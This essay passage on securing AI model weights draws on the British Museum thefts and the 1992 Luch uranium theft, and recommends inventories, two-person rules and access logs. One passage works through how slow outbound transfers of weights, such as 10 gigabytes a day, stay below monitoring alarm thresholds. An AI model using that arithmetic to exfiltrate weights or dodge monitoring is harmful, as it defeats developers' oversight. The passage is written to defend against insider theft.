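Physical objects should be easier to protect than files, because each can be in only one place, provided the owner knows what it has. In August 2023 the British Museum announced that gold jewellery, gems and glass from its stores were missing, stolen or damaged, and that it had dismissed a member of staff.

That December, an independent review reported that roughly 1,500 objects were missing or stolen. Another 350 had lost parts, such as the gold mounts around gems, and about 140 had damage from tools. Many of these objects had never been properly registered, so no routine check would have shown that they were gone. The reviewers made 36 recommendations, including a clear policy on what counts as a registered object and more frequent checks of the storerooms. The museum planned to complete its catalogue within five years by creating or improving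 about 2.4 million records.

The museum accuses a former senior curator of taking the objects over at least a decade and selling many of them online. He denies the allegations. In March 2024, a High Court judge ordered him to return or list any objects he held. His lawyers said he would dispute the museum's claim. At the time of the hearing, police had not charged him and no criminal court had established who took the objects.

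The seller reached buyers through an online auction site. The museum's lawyers alleged that the seller used false names, and some pieces sold for a tiny fraction of their value. Buyers needed no special skills or equipment. A dealer recognised pieces from the museum and warned it in early 2021, but the museum replied that summer that its objects were accounted for. It began to uncover the losses only after a later audit.

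An AI company's forgotten checkpoints and old backups are like the museum's unregistered gems, because nobody checks on a copy that isn't on the list. The museum's response to the dealer is just as relevant, because the first sign of a weight theft may also come from an outsider who notices that an unknown service behaves like a closed model, as hobbyists did when Mistral's model appeared. Someone outside the team responsible for the weights should check such a tip, because members of that team may have copied the file or may not want to find a mistake.

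By May 2024 the museum had recovered 626 objects, about 40% of those missing or stolen, and each recovery undid part of the loss. Recovering a stolen drive full of weights may help convict a thief, but it doesn't restore anything the developer was missing, and it doesn't rule out copies on other drives.

### The uranium at Luch

Luch, a Russian nuclear research plant near Moscow, kept an inventory of its highly enriched uranium, but the inventory left so much room for error that nobody at the plant noticed when an engineer stole 1,538 grams. The engineer, Leonid Smirnov, weighed and accounted for the uranium, and he took small amounts at a time between May and September 1992.

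Every factory that processes uranium loses some in pipes, filters and waste, so its accountants allow for a certain shortfall. They calculate what is missing from a simple balance:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

The Luch plant tolerated a shortfall of about 3% of its material, which Camp calls unusually high in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*. She writes that Smirnov took about 1% of it. If so, the plant had roughly 150 kilograms and would have accepted a loss of about 4.6 kilograms, three times what he stole.

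Smirnov could also work alone with the uranium, and the person who handled the material kept the accounts for it. The plant had no radiation detectors at its exits, and nobody searched bags. Camp concludes that a two-person rule, a stronger security culture and better physical security would probably have exposed or prevented the theft.

In a 1996 interview with Frontline, Smirnov said that inflation had destroyed the value of his salary and that a newspaper article about another uranium theft had given him the idea. He wanted a new refrigerator and stove, and hoped for $500 at most. He had no buyer, but planned to approach companies in Moscow and hint at what he had. He kept a small sample at home for a buyer to test. He had foreseen that he would need to prove the uranium was genuine, but assumed he would easily find a customer.

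Police caught Smirnov by accident. By his account, he was waiting for a train to Moscow with the uranium when he met some neighbours whom the police suspected of stealing batteries, and officers detained them all. In Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents*, police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment. In both accounts, the nuclear safeguards played no part in his arrest. A court gave him three years' probation.

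The lesson for AI companies is to add up small losses instead of judging each one separately. If a thief takes an amount *t* in every period, and the balance normally varies by an amount *s*, then after *n* periods:

strength of the signal = (*t* ÷ *s*) × √*n*

The stolen total grows in proportion to the number of months, while random measurement errors partly cancel out and grow only with its square root. Smirnov took about 385 grams a month if the theft lasted four months. With a normal monthly variation of 400 grams, the total stolen after four months would have been only 1.9 times the expected random error, below a common alarm threshold of 3. With a variation of 200 grams, it would have been 3.9 times. Both variations are guesses, but they show that adding up losses detects a theft only if the measurements are precise enough.

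The same formula applies to data leaving a computer cluster. Suppose a thief sends out 10 gigabytes a day, hidden in traffic that normally varies by 50 gigabytes a day. Stealing a 500-gigabyte compressed copy takes 50 days, and the signal by then is only 1.4. Stealing the full 2-terabyte file takes 200 days, and even then the signal is 2.8. The developer needs a tighter limit, or a more precise record of who sent what, so that the normal variation for each person or machine is much smaller.

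### Who buys stolen nuclear material?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has collected reports of lost, stolen and smuggled nuclear and other radioactive material since 1993. By the end of 2025 it had counted 4,626 incidents, of which 359 (nearly 8%) were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Most of the rest involved matters such as improper disposal, and 24% lacked enough information to establish a motive.

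Nuclear Engineering International reports 730 incidents of theft or attempted theft of radioactive material. Almost 55% of them, or about 400, happened during authorised transport, and owners have not recovered the material in more than 59% of those cases. The figures suggest a loose parallel with drives that carry weights between sites. The parallel is loose because the IAEA could confirm a link with trafficking in only about 4% of thefts, and many thieves may have wanted the vehicle or the equipment rather than the radioactive source inside it.

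The number of incidents reported in a given year is a poor measure of danger. States reported 236 in 2025 and 147 in 2024, but late reports of older incidents explain the increase. Only three of the 147 likely involved trafficking or malicious use, according to the IAEA (2025). The database also leaves out thefts that the plant didn't notice and, because reporting is voluntary, thefts that the government kept secret.

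Zaitseva and Hand's *Nuclear Smuggling Chains*, a study of 700 incidents between 1991 and 2002, divides the trade into suppliers, intermediaries and end users. The suppliers had access to the material and included civilian employees, from technicians to top managers, as well as soldiers and security guards. The intermediaries ranged from amateurs to opportunistic businesses and organised crime groups.

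Similar groups could supply weights: engineers, executives, data-centre guards, and staff at government customers. The range from technicians to top managers is a warning, because many staff rules assume that senior people are honest. The intermediaries would probably differ more. Nuclear smugglers have to move a physical object across borders, so someone with a truck and a friendly customs officer can help them. A seller of weights needs someone who knows a buyer with chips to run the model and can vouch for the file.

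Much less is known about the end users. The IAEA doesn't know how many sales have succeeded, and it finds it hard to describe a real nuclear market. Most known traffickers were opportunists with poor plans and few resources, although a few cases in the past decade looked better organised. Some sellers claimed that ordinary material was radioactive, and some buyers were undercover police. In 1994 German police seized 363 grams of plutonium at Munich airport after undercover agents showed interest in buying some, and a parliamentary inquiry later examined whether the operation had encouraged the smuggling.

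Smugglers who met undercover agents could mistake them for real buyers and conclude that a market existed. Police could also pose as buyers of stolen weights, which would make it harder for sellers to trust offers that look genuine. This would deter opportunists more than a thief who already works for a state. A convincing fake buyer may also persuade somebody to steal, a risk that drew criticism in Germany.

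Weapons-grade material is a much smaller part of the record. Zaitseva and Steinhausler counted 25 incidents involving highly enriched uranium or plutonium by 2004, most with material known or suspected to come from Russian plants. Authorities had intercepted 39 kilograms. Most seizures involved only grams, and the last seizure of kilograms was in 1994. This might mean that thefts became rare after security improved, or that careful thieves avoid arrest. With weights, it is even harder to tell which explanation is right, because there may be no physical object to seize.

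### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Bunn and Sagan took lessons for nuclear sites from other fields, and AI companies can in turn borrow several from nuclear sites. Both need an accurate inventory, different people to handle the asset and to account for it, and a rule that nobody works alone with it. These measures would have made Smirnov's theft much harder, and they would make weights harder to steal.

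An inventory can reveal that uranium is missing, but it can't reveal that someone has copied a model's weights. If a uranium plant starts an inventory period with 150 kilograms, moves nothing in or out, and ends with 148.5, then 1.5 kilograms are missing. A developer that starts with one registered copy of a model still has that copy after somebody duplicates it, so the inventory shows no loss. Detecting a theft of weights therefore depends on access logs and records of outgoing data.

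The two-person rule also has to work differently for weights. A colleague in Smirnov's laboratory could have seen him fill a container, but an engineer sitting beside another engineer probably can't tell from the screen whether a background program is copying a file. The software has to block the operation until a second person approves it, and that person has to understand what they are approving. Guards also lose one of their best tools, because a detector at the door can pick up radiation from uranium, while a drive full of weights looks like any other drive.

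Uranium is harder to steal in useful quantities than model weights are. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as the rough amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb. Smirnov's haul contained about 1.4 kilograms, under 6% of that, so a buyer would have had to combine it with many similar thefts. A buyer with a complete copy of a model needs only computers to use it. The thief can also sell the same file repeatedly, whereas Smirnov could have sold each gram only once.

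Some differences favour the AI developer. Highly enriched uranium stays useful for longer than any institution is likely to guard it, and no legal substitute will ever be freely available, so a theft from 1992 could still matter today. A three-year-old AI model, however, is usually worse than one anyone can download for free. A developer therefore has to protect each model intensely for only a fairly short time, and can relax once open models have caught up.

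The failed uranium sellers are also weak evidence that weight thieves would fail, because an insider who already has a user for the weights avoids most of the problems those sellers faced. Smirnov's difficulty was that he stole first and planned to look for a customer later, and a weight thief who did the same would struggle too. But the TSMC and Coinbase thefts began with someone who already knew how to use the material, and Peter Williams sold exploits to a broker that advertised its prices.

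The table compares the assets on the six points. Its entries on loss of value are rough judgements, and the row on weights describes a leading closed model.

| Asset | Can a thief copy it? | Does the owner notice? | Size | What a buyer needs | How fast it loses value | Can the owner recover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, perfectly | Only through logs, or if a copy surfaces | Terabytes; less when compressed | Dozens of linked chips and engineers | Within about a year, as open models catch up | No |
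| CIA hacking tools | Yes, perfectly | After about a year, when WikiLeaks announced it | 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes taken | Skilled hackers | Quickly, once software makers fix the flaws | No |
| TSMC process secrets | Yes, even in part | After as long as two years | Documents | A chip factory or an equipment business | Over a few years | No, but courts can punish their use |
| Coinbase customer records | Yes, one person at a time | Within months, through monitoring | Small | A way to contact the victims | Slowly | No, but the company can warn and repay customers |
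| AI know-how | Yes, even from memory | Rarely | A few sentences to a large body of code | Chips, data and engineers | Over weeks to years | No |
| British Museum gems | No | After years, because the catalogue was incomplete | Small enough for a pocket | Nothing special | Hardly at all | Yes; 626 objects by May 2024 |
| Highly enriched uranium | No | Only if the shortfall exceeds the allowance | About 1.5 kilograms at Luch | A specialised laboratory and much more uranium | Hardly at all | Yes, if police find it |
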